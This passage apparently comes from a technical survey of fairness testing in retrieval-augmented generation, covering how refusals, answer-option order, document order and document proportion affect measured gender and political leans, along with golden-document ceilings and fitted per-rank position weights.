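A refusal scores 0, the same as perfect balance. Mistral, another of the four models, refused every gender question when it had no documents, and so scored exactly 0. Zhao and colleagues say plainly that this is not fairness, and advise reading the score together with the share of questions answered. Gemma 2 shows how much difference this makes. The last column below divides the score by the share of questions answered:

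| Documents given to Gemma 2 | Output bias score | Refused | Score among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.032 | 96.8% | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.673 | 14.5% | −0.79 |
| 2 | −0.486 | 43.2% | −0.86 |
| 3 | −0.468 | 48.6% | −0.91 |
| 5 | −0.418 | 53.6% | −0.90 |

Without documents, Gemma answered only about seven questions and named the man each time. Going from one document to five seems to reduce the lean by more than a third, but the lean grew among the questions Gemma answered. With five documents, Gemma also appears more balanced than Llama (−0.418 against −0.664), although it named the man in about 95% of its answers. The last column can also mislead, because Gemma answered a different set of questions for each number of documents and may have refused those where the documents were most mixed.

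GD can have the same problem, depending on the denominator. Wu and colleagues divide by accepted replies, so refusals do not pull their S1 figure towards zero, but refusals lower the figure in Park and colleagues' version. Their medicine topic had a GD of just +0.0046, but 58.6% of the replies were "Neither" or "Insufficient information", and only 17.7% were the correct "Both".

A high rate of "Both" also makes GD small, though for a better reason. On the sociology questions made from TREC, the system of Park and colleagues said "Both" 92.1% of the time, named only the man 5.5% of the time and only the woman 1.5%. The GD of about 0.04 is correctly small, because the system rarely left anyone out. But when it did, it left out the woman nearly four times out of five.

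### Opposite leans that cancel

The signed mean of −0.0004 and mean absolute disparity of 0.0175 that Park and colleagues use to illustrate cancellation cover only five topics, not all nine in the study. The five are actors and filmmakers, human rights, literature, the Netherlands and sociology, on questions from RoMQA, a dataset in which each question has many correct answers. The full results are less tidy. Positive figures here favour men:

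| Topic | RoMQA questions | GD on RoMQA | GD on TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | 216 | +0.0211 | +0.0385 |
| Computer science | 50 | −0.0072 | +0.0002 |
| Former countries | 104 | −0.0121 | +0.0083 |
| Human rights | 15 | −0.0356 | −0.0073 |
| Literature | 209 | +0.0024 | −0.0031 |
| Medicine | 26 | +0.0046 | +0.0343 |
| Netherlands | 46 | +0.0194 | −0.0049 |
| Sociology | 274 | −0.0092 | +0.0396 |
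| Southeast Asia | 21 | −0.0409 | +0.0043 |
| Signed mean | | −0.0064 | +0.0122 |
| Mean absolute disparity | | 0.0169 | 0.0156 |

On RoMQA, the signed mean over all nine topics is a bit more than a third of the absolute mean, so a bit less than two-thirds of the disparity cancels out. On TREC, little cancels out because most of the large leans favour men. The direction of the lean on RoMQA also depends on the weighting. The average over topics leans towards women, but counting every reply equally gives a tiny lean towards men, with the system naming only the man in 9.3% of replies and only the woman in 9.2%.

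Only three of the nine topics also leaned the same way on both datasets, though several of the values are close to zero. Sociology, for example, favoured women slightly on RoMQA and men by four points on TREC. The lean is specific to a particular set of questions and people, so it would be wrong to conclude that a system "favours women on sociology" in general.

Some of the measured disparity may be noise. The two largest leans on RoMQA come from the two topics with the fewest questions (15 and 21). To guard against noise, Park and colleagues split the people in each dataset into separate samples and kept a topic only if its GD had the same sign in both samples, on both datasets. Nine of the 16 remaining candidate topics passed. About four would have passed if the signs were random, so at least some of the leans are probably real. The filter also tends to remove topics with very small leans,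 so the average of 0.0169 may overstate the disparity on a typical topic.

### A checklist for reading or running a test

1. Option order. The S1 template of Wu and colleagues lists the man first, although an illustration in the same paper lists the woman first. Suppose a model names a single person in 46% of accepted replies and picks whoever comes first 52% of the time, regardless of gender. With the man always first, GD would be −0.018, close to the −0.022 reported for Naive. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats the size of such order effects as well established and their direction as disputed. It also reports that telling the model that the order is random does not remove them. Asking each question in both orders balances them out, and Park and colleagues randomise the order. To measure the effect itself, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts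 the correct answer in each position in turn and compares accuracy. Easy questions can hide the effect, since *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models that could detect it only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

2. Number of pairs, and of topics. A hundred pairs on one topic contain less information than a hundred unrelated pairs. If replies on the same topic have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 99ρ. A correlation of only 0.02 (an invented value) would widen the margin for Naive from ±0.020 to ±0.035, which is more than any of the six gender figures in S1.

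3. Confidence intervals. Wu and colleagues give none for their GD figures. One simple method is to draw 48 topics at random from the 48, allowing repeats, recalculate GD, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two systems that answered the same questions, apply the method to the difference between them. A quick test with 200 accepted replies has a margin of about ±0.09 even if the pairs are independent, so it can detect only large leans.

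4. Refusals. Report the refusal rate, and the lean among answered questions next to the lean over all of them. "Neither" and "Insufficient information" need separate counts. In S1 the first is a wrong answer about two people, while the second is a refusal to judge.

5. Figures for each topic. Give the number of questions with each one, because the mean absolute disparity is above zero even for a system with no lean. With 100 pairs per topic and the same mix of replies as Naive, chance alone would produce a mean absolute GD of about 0.06. Comparing topics therefore takes far more pairs per topic than Wu and colleagues used. Park and colleagues had about 8,000 test questions per topic on TREC.

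## Testing the ceiling with golden documents

When a system's answers lean towards men, the retriever may have missed the women's biographies, or the generator may have received them and still named the men. Researchers can separate these causes with golden documents, which they know support a correct answer and add to the retrieved set by hand. If the generator receives one golden document about the woman and one about the man, missing evidence cannot explain a lean. The test also shows roughly how much accuracy the system could gain from perfect retrieval, so researchers treat the result as a ceiling. The method is only for testing, since golden documents cannot be identified in a live system.

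### One document for each person

Wu and colleagues ran this test on their S1 gender questions, where both people are relevant. They first used the E5-base retriever to select two documents, then replaced these with the two people's own Wikipedia articles, putting the man's first in one run and the woman's first in another. They tested both the plain pipeline (Naive) and one that compresses the documents (Selective-Context). A positive GD means a lean towards women.

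| Documents given to the model | Exact match, Naive | GD, Naive | Exact match, Selective-Context | GD, Selective-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two retrieved documents | 0.879 | +0.0415 | 0.858 | +0.0379 |
| Golden, man first | 0.964 | −0.1327 | 0.954 | −0.1879 |
| Golden, woman first | 0.968 | −0.0088 | 0.954 | +0.0002 |

Golden documents made the answers more accurate in either order. With Naive, wrong answers fell from 12.1% to between 3% and 4%. If the test used all 4,800 questions, the two orders differed by only about 18 correct answers.

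Order had a much larger effect on the lean. Replies naming only the man outnumbered those naming only the woman by about 610 when the man's article came first, compared with about 40 when the woman's article came first. Swapping the articles moved GD by 0.124 with Naive and 0.188 with Selective-Context. Wu and colleagues do not explain why compression made order matter more. Selective-Context deletes wording that a language model can easily predict. The second biography may be more predictable because it covers the same topic as the first, so it may lose more text.

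Wu and colleagues conclude that putting the woman first largely removes the bias and may also raise accuracy. However, the accuracy gain came from replacing the documents, and it was just as large with the man first. A live system that only reorders the documents it retrieves is unlikely to get that gain.

The average of the two orders is −0.071 for Naive and −0.094 for Selective-Context. The answers therefore leaned towards men even when each person had one supporting document and came first equally often. Putting the woman first offsets this lean but does not remove its cause.

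Wu and colleagues suggest ranking women's documents first in more and more of the results until the lean disappears. If p is the share of questions with the woman's article first, the Naive figures give approximately

GD = −0.133 + 0.124p

This is −0.071 at p = 0.5 and −0.009 at p = 1. Order alone only just balances the answers here, and would not have been enough if the model had been slightly more biased towards men.

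With ordinary retrieval, the pipeline leaned slightly towards women, 0.112 above the golden average. This is probably because E5-base ranked the women's own articles higher on average, which would have hidden the generator's lean towards men. Improving the retriever could therefore make the answers more accurate but less balanced.

Wu and colleagues do not report the share of "Both" replies for this test, but an upper limit can be calculated from GD. In the run with Naive and the man first, at least 13.3% of the accepted replies named only one person, so at most 83.6% of all replies were "Both". Park and colleagues accept only "Both", and under their stricter rule, accuracy in that run would have been at most 0.836.

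### Where the remaining lean could come from

The average lean of −0.071 is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin for GD is widest if the model never says "Both", at about ±0.029 for each run. It would be ±0.05 if replies on the same topic had a correlation of 0.02, the invented value used earlier. The average lean is still larger than that. The effect of swapping the articles, 0.124, also exceeds the widest margin for a difference between the two runs, about ±0.10. The two values closest to zero are less certain and could reflect a true lean of a few points in either direction.

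A more serious problem is the order of the answer options. If the experiment followed the published template, the man came first in every question. The possible effects can be written as

GD ≈ g + a·d + b·o

Here d is +1 if the woman's document comes first and −1 if the man's does, and o is the same for the answer options. The effects of document order and option order are a and b, and g is the lean that remains after averaging over both. With o fixed at −1, the difference between the runs gives a = 0.062, but their average gives only g − b = −0.071. It could reflect a lean towards men (g = −0.071), a preference for the first option (b = 0.071), or a mixture. The two simple explanations fit the published figures equally well, but predict different results if the woman is listed first:

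| Document order | Man listed first (published) | Woman listed first, if the lean is about gender | Woman listed first, if the lean is about option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's article first | −0.133 | −0.133 | +0.009 |
| Woman's article first | −0.009 | −0.009 | +0.133 |

If option order is the cause, a system that always puts the woman's article first would lean 13 points towards women whenever the question also listed her first. Option order would need to have only a slightly larger effect than document order. The code that Wu and colleagues released should show which option order they used.

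Other work has found order effects at least this large, though on different tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of texts in both orders and had to choose one. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the model. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV, and most substantially favoured whichever candidate came first.

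The documents may also provide unequal evidence, since the model received only the first 100 words of each article. If the men's articles tend to state their profession sooner or more plainly, the model could name men more often for that reason rather than because it prefers men. Rozado avoided this problem by showing each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped, so that each CV belonged once to a man and once to a woman. Swapping the names in biographies of real people would make the documents false.

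### What kind of ceiling it is

Researchers who study accuracy rather than fairness use the same method, often calling it "oracle context". *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) describes a generator's score with only the correct context as its upper bound, and its score with no documents as its lower bound. On most of its datasets, the upper bound was below 40% on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer.

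The ceiling can be low because the generator fails to use the documents it receives. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures by four small models that had been given a passage containing the answer, and in most of them the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The 3% to 4% of wrong answers that remained in the Naive test may have a similar cause, or the 100-word extracts may have omitted the person's connection to the topic. In either case, the ceiling is specific to the generator and the form of the documents used in the test.

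The golden-document ceiling is not a strict maximum either. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found scientific questions that models got wrong when given the golden context but right when they could search repeatedly. Long golden contexts explained only part of this, because many of the newly solved questions had contexts no longer than those the models had already handled.

Golden documents remove distraction as well as supplying missing evidence. *VELD-QA* (2026) separates these effects by comparing golden pages with retrieved pages in long documents. When the three retrieved pages included every golden page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with golden pages alone, but they scored 35 to 39 points lower when a golden page was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, scored 25.9 points lower even with every golden page present. When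 the Gemini models made errors despite having every golden page, they usually cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The gain of about nine points that Wu and colleagues found could come from better evidence, less distraction or both.

Keeping some irrelevant documents in the input makes the comparison more realistic. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave models every golden article plus 20 distractors. On a pilot set of 50 questions, this still produced more accurate answers than ordinary retrieval with up to 100 results.

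Kim and Diaz instead set their ceiling at the highest answer quality observed in any run with the same generator, including runs with an oracle retriever. They express other results as a fraction of this ceiling. The oracle retriever ranks every document that is useful to a particular generator above all the others, in random order within each set. With three useful documents out of five, there are 3! × 2! = 12 possible orders.

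This has two advantages over using a person's own article. The oracle's ranking reflects what helps the generator, and no single document order determines the ceiling. But Kim and Diaz tested each document separately, and acknowledge that several documents together may have a different effect. Two biographies might each be useful alone but redundant together. The ceiling is an observed maximum, so it also depends on which runs they included. And since the oracle ignores groups, it could fill all five places with useful documents about men and still reach the ceiling.

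None of these methods puts a limit on fairness. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GD ranged from −0.188 to almost zero while exact match stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. An accuracy score that accepts either person does not show which one the model picks more often. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) finds that random passage order is about as accurate as more careful arrangements, but for the same reason this does not contradict the ordering result. The evidence on order is mixed even for accuracy, since *Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of the relevant documents and found substantial differences in performance.

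### The effect of proportion

The golden test by Wu and colleagues changed only the order of the documents. Each person always had one of the two.

Other studies suggest that proportion matters too. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 questions with two correct answers. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one to three. All the documents were accurate and relevant. When Llama 3.3 70B received them all in a single prompt, its performance fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, apparently because it more often omitted the answer with less support.

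A test with equal numbers from each group can also miss a bias that appears only when the numbers are unequal. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) tested how models selected references from pools with different proportions of male and female authors. No model showed a significant gender bias when the pool was evenly split, but GPT-4o favoured men in uneven pools, whether men were the minority or the majority.

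Counting documents is not enough because some may repeat each other. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Distinct documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77%. Two passages that repeat the same facts about one woman could therefore influence the answer at least as much as two that add new information.

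Naphade also reports that the models agreed with the side that had more documents about 70% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since a model may have favored that side before reading anything. The results on document order are consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. With one document on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the supporting document came first.

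### A fuller test

A better test would vary document order, option order and proportion together. The following design uses four documents per question, the smallest number that allows both an even split and a majority for either group.

1. Choose the questions. The data page of TREC's *2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2022) provides the topics and relevance judgments. Drawing 25 pairs of a relevant woman and a relevant man from each of the 48 topics gives 1,200 questions.

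2. Prepare three golden passages about each person. They should be of similar length, contain different facts and each support the person's relevance to the topic. People with very short articles will have to be left out, which may exclude more women than men, so the number excluded from each group belongs in the results.

3. Vary the proportion and document order. With one passage about the woman and three about the man, hers can go in any of four places. An even split has six arrangements, and three passages about the woman have four more, for a total of 14. Using all of them keeps the two factors separate, because each group's average rank is 2.5 whatever its share.

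4. Ask every question with the man listed first and again with the woman listed first. This makes 28 conditions and 33,600 replies per model. "Both" can stay in third place, although its position may affect how often the model chooses it. To balance all five options, a Latin square uses five orders in which each option appears once in every position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used a similar design with ten options and found negligible position effects. If the options have numbers, reversing the numbers on some questions helps to distinguish a preference for early options from a preference for low numbers. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used this control and found that order was the main cause.

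5. Add control runs. Asking the questions without documents shows how the model leans beforehand. Adding irrelevant passages to the golden ones measures the effect of distraction. A smaller set about fictional people, with the names swapped between otherwise identical biographies, removes differences in the evidence.

6. Separate the candidates from their groups. In the main test, a passage about a woman is also evidence for the woman in the question. A real rebalancing system may instead add biographies of other women. An extra run should therefore keep one passage about each candidate and fill the other two places with people who are not among the options. If the answers change with the gender of those people, the group mix matters apart from the evidence for each candidate.

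7. Include questions with only one right answer. In S4, where only the man is relevant, putting the woman's article first might make the model name her wrongly. The S1 results cannot show this cost.

8. Repeat the test on several model families, and with longer extracts. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models differed widely in how strongly they favoured female-named candidates, and for Llama 3.3 70B the preference was not statistically significant. A result from Llama 3 alone says little about other generators.

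An analyst can calculate the output bias score with "Both" counted as 0, count wrong answers and refusals separately, and then compare the replies to the same question under the two option orders. If the model names the same person both times, it favors that person or that evidence. If it names whoever comes first both times, the order is affecting its answer. A reply of "Both" in one order and a single name in the other suggests a weaker effect, which an overall average would hide.

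Every estimate needs an interval that accounts for topics, pairs and models recurring across replies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* estimated an advantage for female names of 0.162 points (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203), using a statistical model that accounts for replies sharing a résumé, a pair of names or an AI model. The same approach would work here, with topics and pairs of people in place of résumés and names. In each of the 28 conditions, 1,200 questions give a margin of about ±0.04 if roughly half the replies are "Both", before accounting for shared topics. Comparisons that combine many conditions will usually be more precise.

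Averaging the even-split results over both kinds of order gives the lean that the published experiment could not isolate. One can also estimate position weights from the results for each arrangement, as Zhao and colleagues do. Suppose the lean at an even split is −0.071, and replacing one passage about the man with a third about the woman moves it by +0.10 (an invented value). Making this replacement in every question would overshoot to +0.029. Making it in about 71% of questions, with an even split in the rest, would bring the average lean to zero.

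## Estimating how much each position matters

Swapping two biographies moved the answers in the golden-document test by 12 to 19 points. Five biographies can be ordered in many more ways, so a system that passes five to its model needs an estimate of how much each position affects the answer. To get this estimate for a given model, Zhao and colleagues vary the group of the document at every rank, record how the answers shift, and fit one weight per rank.

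### The one-document version

The method began with a single document. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues wrote questions on 200 political topics and offered the model a liberal and a conservative answer to each. They split the document collection into liberal and conservative parts and retrieved the best match from each. Without this split, a retriever that strongly favours one side might return many documents from that side before the first from the other.

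A weighted coin then picks which of the two documents the model receives. If it picks the conservative one with probability m, the retrieval bias is

E = 2m − 1

which runs from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). Kim and colleagues had earlier varied the same quantity by fine-tuning a retriever 40 times. The coin is cheaper, and it sets the bias exactly.

For all four models in the study, the output bias score followed a straight line, R_b = s × E + b. Apart from chance variation, the experiment's design guarantees this, because each question has the same two candidate documents at every value of m. If the score is −0.9 when every question gets its liberal document and +0.5 when every question gets its conservative one (invented figures), choosing between them with a fair coin must give −0.2 on average, whatever the model. The informative result is the slope, 0.7 in this example,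 which measures how strongly the model follows the document.

It is safer to read the intercept b as the predicted lean when the documents are evenly split. *ReFaRAG* equates b with the model's lean when it has no documents, but the political results contradict this. Llama scored −0.74 without documents, and the retrieved documents leaned slightly liberal (−0.17), so with a slope between 0 and 1 the formula would put Llama between −0.74 and −0.91. Its score with ordinary retrieval was −0.33. Receiving a document at all, from either side, evidently changed how Llama answered.

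### A separate coin for each rank

The 2026 study extends the method to k documents:

1. Split the collection by group.
2. For each question, retrieve candidates from each part.
3. At rank p, choose a document from the first group with probability m_p, and otherwise from the second. The retrieval bias at that rank is E_p = 2m_p − 1.
4. Run the whole question set and calculate the output bias score.
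5. Repeat with other combinations of probabilities, then use linear regression to find the weights w_p and intercept b that best fit

R_b = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + b

The number of combinations grows quickly with k, so Zhao and colleagues used a coarser grid for longer lists:

| k | Values of E_p at each rank | Matching m_p | Combinations | Replies per model, 220 gender questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
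| 2 | ±1, ±0.6, ±0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 36 | 7,920 |
| 3 | ±1, ±1/3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 64 | 14,080 |
| 5 | −1, 0, +1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 243 | 53,460 |

They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. They used 200 political questions in addition to the gender questions. On the political questions, a positive score means the model leans towards conservative answers.

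### A worked case

Suppose a model receives two biographies, and the fitted formula is R_b = 0.5E₁ + 0.3E₂ − 0.2. There are four possible lists:

| First biography | Second biography | Calculation | Predicted lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | woman | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 | +0.6 |
| woman | man | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 | 0 |
| man | woman | −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 | −0.4 |
| man | man | −0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 | −1.0 |

When the retrieved documents are one biography of a man and one of a woman, the answers are balanced if the woman's biography comes first and lean clearly towards men if it comes second. In general, swapping the two documents changes the lean by 2(w₁ − w₂).

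The system could also reach zero without the woman-first list, by giving 40% of questions two women and the other 60% a man followed by a woman (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0). Women would then hold 70% of the places instead of 50%. The formula rates the two policies as equally fair because it predicts only the average over all questions.

For some models, no choice of documents can bring the predicted lean to zero. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.1 and the intercept b is −0.5, even putting two women in every list leaves the predicted lean at −0.2. Retrieval can offset the intercept only if the size of b is no greater than the sum of the sizes of the weights. Scores range from −1 to +1, so when the formula holds exactly, the sizes of the intercept and the weights add up to at most 1. An intercept beyond ±0.5 is therefore always too large to offset. Zhao and colleagues warn about this problem for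 Qwen, whose intercept on political questions is strongly liberal.

### How the four models lean before any correction

The same study measured each model without documents and with ordinary retrieval:

| Model | Political, no documents | Political, k = 1 | Political, k = 5 | Gender, no documents | Gender, k = 1 | Gender, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.720 | −0.300 | −0.250 | −0.073 | −0.800 | −0.664 |
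| Gemma | −0.100 | −0.165 | −0.135 | −0.032 | −0.673 | −0.418 |
| Mistral | −0.225 | −0.320 | −0.365 | 0 | −0.782 | −0.495 |
| Qwen | −0.800 | −0.320 | −0.420 | −0.255 | −0.791 | −0.482 |

Retrieval moved Llama and Qwen towards balance on politics and away from it on gender. Much of this difference comes from the collections. The political collection has equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, and the first-ranked documents lean only slightly liberal (−0.12). The gender collection is mostly about men, and the first-ranked documents score −0.8, which means a man's biography comes first about nine times in ten. With one document, Llama's answers had exactly the same lean as the documents. All four models leaned less with five documents than with one, probably because more women appear at the lower ranks.

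When refusals are left out of the average, all four models lean less on political questions with documents than without. Gemma's lean fell from about −0.91 to −0.20 and Mistral's from −0.65 to −0.38, though Gemma's first figure is very rough because it answered only 22 questions without documents. When refusals are included, these two models seem to lean more with documents because they refused fewer questions. Gemma refused 89% of the political questions without documents and 33.5% with five, while Mistral refused 65.5% and 4.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest in *ReFaRAG* that a model may take the documents as a sign of what the user thinks, or that outside text may weaken its training to avoid such questions.

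### How well the formula predicts

To test the formula, Zhao and colleagues divided the combinations of probabilities into five parts, fitted the weights on four and predicted the fifth. They repeated this until they had a prediction for every combination. Their main measure of fit, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

On political questions, R² ranged from 0.899 to 0.987 and the average error from 0.030 to 0.081. Chance probably explains part of that error, because with 200 questions and a coin toss for each document, the score for one combination can vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to about 0.07. On gender, R² was 0.987 to 0.991 with two documents. It stayed at 0.973 or above for Llama at every k, but fell to 0.398 for Gemma with five documents. An R² of 0.398 means the typical error is 78% of the error from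 guessing the average every time. By the study's count, the formula predicts unseen combinations in 17 of the 24 cases (four models, two topics, three values of k).

Gemma's refusals are a likely cause of its poor fit, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. A refusal scores 0, so the regression uses one set of weights to fit both whether Gemma names anyone and which person it names. A document that makes Gemma refuse more often could get a nonzero weight even if it doesn't change which person Gemma prefers. Fitting the refusal rate separately would show how much of the poor fit comes from refusals.

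For Mistral and Qwen, the formula instead tended to underestimate how extreme the most extreme scores were. This would happen if documents that agree reinforce each other, but any imperfect regression also makes predictions less extreme than the actual scores.

These tests used new mixes of documents but the same questions. To test new questions, Zhao and colleagues took the weights from one political question set, chose mixes that should give zero bias, and tried them on another set. Every bias score was closer to zero than with ordinary retrieval. This is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, since any score between −0.47 and +0.47 would pass for Qwen with three documents. They did not run this test for gender.

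### Where the weight falls

The weights differ between models, and for the same model they differ between topics:

| Model | Political questions | Gender questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | mostly early ranks | mostly early ranks |
| Gemma | mostly early ranks | fairly even |
| Mistral | early and late ranks | fairly even |
| Qwen | fairly even | more on later ranks |

Only Llama keeps the same pattern when the topic changes from politics to gender. Placing women's biographies first would have the most effect on Llama's answers, but for Qwen the first positions are the weaker ones. We couldn't predict this difference from the general idea that models favor the top of a list. Because the pattern can change between topics, weights from political questions are a poor guide to gender questions, even for the same model. Within politics, the patterns were similar on the two question sets, although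 the exact values changed.

Each rank has less influence as k grows. Replacing one biography therefore has less effect in a list of five than in a list of two, and a system with long lists has to change several positions at once.

With five documents, some of the gender weights are negative, which means that a woman's biography at that rank moves the answers towards men. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting information causes this. The negative weights could also be specific to the questions used, because the comparison between question sets covers only politics. A rebalancing program that used a small negative weight would put a man's biography at that rank to move the answers towards women, which seems unwise unless the result is repeated on other questions.

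The intercepts are harder to interpret than the weights. In both of the example questions that Zhao and colleagues print, the man or the conservative statement is option A. If that order was the same throughout, a preference for option A would be part of b. It would have little effect on the weights, because the options stay the same while the documents change. As an indication of the possible size, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports that moving the correct option among four positions changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to 6.6 points when the model had to answer directly.

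### Do the effects add up?

Zhao and colleagues state two assumptions: the effects of the documents add up, and the influence of each does not depend on the others. In the formula these come to much the same thing, namely that no term combines two ranks. With two documents and independent coins, the exact average would be

R_b = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + cE₁E₂ + b

and the assumptions require c to be zero. The high R² values do not establish this. Take the worked case and add an interaction of c = 0.1. The woman-first list, which should be balanced, now gives −0.1. Yet on the grid of 36 combinations the simple formula would still reach an R² of 0.986, because most combinations use coins that average the interaction away. The published figures for two documents are hardly any higher (0.987 to 0.991). They are compatible with no interaction at all, but also with an error as large as the 0.1 that Zhao and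 colleagues allow as the limit on bias in FARO, the algorithm that uses these weights to choose documents.

Other experiments show clear interactions. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Average accuracy was:

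| Documents given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% |

The correct document alone adds 9.2 points and the incorrect one alone takes away 39.9. If the effects added up, the two together would give 51.7%. The actual results are 20 to 31 points higher, so the incorrect document does far less damage when the correct one is there to contradict it. Adding up weights from one-document tests is therefore an unreliable way to predict results for a longer list. The formula could still hold for a fixed k, because Zhao and colleagues fit new weights for each list length.

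The number of documents already on one side also matters. In Naphade's experiments, when distinct opposing documents changed Llama 3.1 70B's initial answer, it took an average of only 1.27 documents. The first was usually enough, which left little for later ones to change. Paraphrases had an advantage over distinct documents only in longer lists. If the input already had one document for each side, models needed more new evidence to change their answers. For a rebalancing system, this suggests that adding the first woman to a list may matter more than adding a second.

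Research on accuracy also relies on additivity. *ReFaRAG* and its successor change documents at random. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead removes each document in turn, measures how much worse the answer becomes, and adds up these influences to evaluate a set of documents. Suppose two biographies contain the same essential fact. Removing either one changes nothing, so both have an influence of zero. The method keeps only documents with positive influence, so it would discard both.

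Even so, an additive formula can be useful when it is not strictly true. Its weights average over the interactions among documents the system typically retrieves, and for Llama the formula predicts very well. It is more likely to predict poorly for lists that differ from the typical one, such as a list with near-duplicate biographies.

### Is equal attention a reasonable assumption?

Kim and Diaz assume equal attention, so the weights in the formula are equal and only the number of women counts. With weights of 0.4 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, the worked case would give −0.2 for one woman and one man in either order. That is the correct average of the two orders (0 and −0.4), so the assumption does no harm if a system shuffles every list, but it is misleading when the order is always the same. Kim and Diaz cite evidence that generators are sensitive to where useful information appears.

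The best-known evidence mostly no longer applies to current models. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that accuracy for GPT-3.5 could fall by more than 20 points when the one useful document moved to the middle of a long input. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeats this kind of test with 20 documents and newer models. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, a two-point gap is hard to distinguish from chance. Most models still did slightly better with the useful document at the start or end, and accuracy varied less with position for models that reasoned at length before answering.

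This result doesn't settle whether large models give equal attention to every position, because the other 19 documents in that test were irrelevant and the model only had to find the useful one. Rebalancing concerns lists in which several good documents support different answers. There, position can determine which answer the model gives, even if it reads everything.

When documents do compete, being first usually helps. All six models in the study by Han and colleagues were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 11.1 points on average. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. As a difference between the two position weights, the advantage averages about 0.11 and ranges from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.19 for Phi-4. The golden-document test by Wu and colleagues implies a difference of about 0.06 for Llama 3, on questions that also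 allowed "Both" as an answer. The worked case uses a difference of 0.2, which is at the high end for these models.

Position appears to matter much less in real retrieved lists. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested two of the models that Zhao and colleagues use. In a controlled list of five passages with only one relevant, Qwen 2.5 was right 82.7% of the time with that passage last, 80.8% with it first and 79.0% with it second. In real lists, careful ordering brought no gain, which Cuconasu and colleagues attribute to misleading passages. Retrievers also rank these passages highly, and a good position helps them just as it helps relevant ones. The two effects cancel out in accuracy, but they may not cancel out in a gender lean, because if men's biographies usually come first, the gain from that position usually goes to men.

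*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) provides some direct support for equal attention. It estimated how much each document contributed to the answer. The first documents contributed most when the list was in ranked order, but contributions evened out after shuffling. This suggests that the documents' quality influenced the models more than their position did, at least in short inputs. The prompt also said that the documents were ranked, which gave the models a reason to favour the top ones.

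At the other extreme, *Lost at the End* (2026) found a large position effect in systems that answer questions about images using retrieved text. Accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher when the right passage came first than when it came last, and the middle was about as bad as the end. Weights measured on text alone may therefore be much too even for a system that also handles images.

The effect of position also depends on the prompt's wording. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b pairs of short texts that recommended different answers, and swapped both their order and their roles. The first text had an advantage in all ten versions of the prompt, but the size of the advantage varied about fivefold. If the choice were otherwise even, the first text's chances would be 54% in the version with the weakest effect and 71% in the one with the strongest. The effect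 grew when the two texts were identical except for the answer. Calling one text an official guideline and the other a team update mattered about four times as much as order. The study used only 13 pairs of words from project management, so the exact figures may not carry over to biographies. But it gives good reason to doubt that a position weight depends only on the model, since a different heading above each biography could change it.

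Equal attention to every position is an acceptable first guess for some models (Qwen on politics, or Mistral on gender) but a poor one for Llama. It is probably a better guess for large models that reason before answering, although nobody has yet fitted position weights for gender on such a model.

### Fitting weights for another system

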